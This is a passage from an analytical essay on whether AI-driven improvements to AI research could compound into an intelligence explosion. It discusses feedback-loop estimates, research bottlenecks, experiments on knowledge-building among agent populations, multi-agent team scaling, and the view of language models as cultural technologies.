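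AI does better where a program can score every attempt. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though the models often fail at complicated debugging. An agent with a reliable score can try a thousand variations and keep the best, so it depends less on predicting which ideas are promising.

### Would the gains feed themselves?

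If AI systems improve AI research, small gains could build on one another, as Good suggested in 1965. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Roughly, they calculate that a 1 per cent rise in research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient in the long run, which adds about 0.065 points to the best score on Epoch's index. AI engineers' reports of their own productivity suggest that each point has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared. The extra 0.065 points therefore raises research productivity by about 0.59 per cent, which leads to a further rise of 0.35 per cent, and so on.

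The 0.59 corresponds to Yudkowsky's k, the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. At this value the series sums to about 2.4, so the loop more than doubles the effect of any outside push and then dies away. The loop would need a k above 1 to sustain itself, so each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the present figure of 9 per cent has been rising.

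Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. The calculation assumes that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both triple each year. The same paper also lists an estimate that AI methods as a whole improve tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, each 1 per cent increase in effort would raise efficiency by about 2.1 per cent. The threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year because AI agents do more of the work, which would raise the threshold again.

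The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain. In one survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a multiple of about four for one of its models. In a note for the evaluation group METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop can also start strongly and then stall. If a research project needs two steps of 50 hours each, and AI makes one a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly completes the parts of research it is good at and the remaining parts then hold up progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

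Other forecasters disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely, but the simulation shows how much growth depends on links between fields. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds friction and repetition.

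If k were below 1, AI would need a continuing supply of people and chips to keep improving at the same rate. That would count against a runaway intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't support the one-time view, because each improvement could still be worth as much as the one before.

### Do groups of agents build up knowledge?

People who give culture most of the credit for human intelligence would look for the next large gain in groups of AI systems. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment that began with twenty agents, all running the same language model, on a 50-by-50 grid with scarce food. The agents could move, talk, share or steal energy, and have offspring, but none lived longer than 100 time steps. They could leave knowledge behind in written notes, which later agents could read, edit or destroy.

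In another version of the experiment, agents could write notes but not read them. Each version ran five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| | Agents could read notes | Agents could not read notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival of the population | 1,671 steps | 2,251 steps |
| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Notes rated highly novel | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| Average complexity of notes | 0.68 | 0.60 |

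Agents that could read notes built on them. In one run, early greetings and offers to cooperate led to a joint project, then to rules for sharing energy, and later to a plan that also used other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of notes, each drawing on an earlier one, averaged 175 links, but chains stayed short when the agents couldn't read notes.

That contrast is partly true by definition, since an agent can hardly build on a note it can't read. Other language models also judged which notes were new and which had influenced others. More seriously, the growing library didn't keep the population alive. The populations that couldn't read survived about a third longer, perhaps because their agents had less to attend to. The Inuit of King William Island accumulated knowledge that let them live where others died, and *TerraLingua* shows no such benefit. However, notes couldn't change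 the agents' world, so the agents had no way to invent anything like a kayak.

More memory didn't help either. Agents that could see the previous 20 steps instead of one wrote fewer notes, and their populations lasted only 755 steps on average. The experiment didn't test agents with a more capable model, so it can't show how much more they would have gained from the same notes.

An earlier paper, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), did find a benefit from accumulation. Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error, and each generation could both learn from the one before and explore for itself. With the right balance between learning from predecessors and exploring, the last generation did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. The tasks were small and artificial, with clear rewards, and it is unclear whether accumulation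 would bring the same benefit in open-ended research.

There is also little point in using a group of agents unless it does better than one agent with the same computing power. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same amount of computing power. A team with a coordinator did about 80 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which its members could divide up. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did at least 39 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to help less on tasks that a single agent already did fairly well.

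These results suggest that the value of a group depends on the task, and that better individual agents may need a group less. But the teams worked on short problems and kept nothing from one to the next, so the experiments tested the division of labour rather than cumulative culture, which depends on what a group keeps.

### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that language models are a new way for people to use what other people have learned, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also collect and reorganise information from many people. On this view, it is a mistake to compare language models with minds, and it makes little sense to ask whether one is cleverer than a person.

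Comparing AI models to a library explains why they know so much and why they can be weak on subjects people haven't written about. The comparison fits less well with agents that run hundreds of experiments, because a library can't run experiments or repair machines. It fits AlphaEvolve's mathematical results even less well, although someone could still call them recombinations of human ideas.

AI could bring large gains even if the comparison is right. Printing was a cultural technology too, and it helped some cities grow much faster. In that case, AI's gains would come from transferring knowledge better, and would continue as long as people had new knowledge to transfer.

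A cultural technology can also reduce what a culture produces. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts Henrich's model of how populations keep skills. It assumes that AI helps people copy skills more accurately but makes their results more alike, which leaves fewer lucky improvements to build on. In one case, people let AI do most of the work, which halved both the typical shortfall in copying and the spread of results. In Henrich's formula, those two changes together halve the speed at which a skill improves. People who used AI only for advice fell behind at first but were ahead after 18 generations. The sizes of these effects are assumptions, so the simulation shows a possible danger rather than a measured one.

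In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social view of AI further, describing language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's term for how knowledge builds up over generations without slipping back. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, with institutions to settle their conflicts, and think a single godlike machine may never exist.

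In this version of the cultural account, large gains can recur because there is always another way to organise. But its history gives too little weight to improvements in the individual brain. Evans and colleagues point out that intelligence in primates increased with the size of their social groups, but in living primates, larger groups also go with larger brains. The human brain also tripled in size over two million years while culture was developing.

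Their evidence from AI is open to a similar reply. Evans and his colleagues found that two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write something like a debate between several points of view when they reason through hard problems. Encouraging this debate made their answers more accurate. Models that developers reward only for correct answers also increasingly reason this way. Evans and his colleagues conclude that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. But the whole debate takes place in a single network, whose knowledge and skill limit every point of view in it. A person who learns to argue both sides of a question becomes a better thinker, and that is a gain in individual ability even if it has a social origin.
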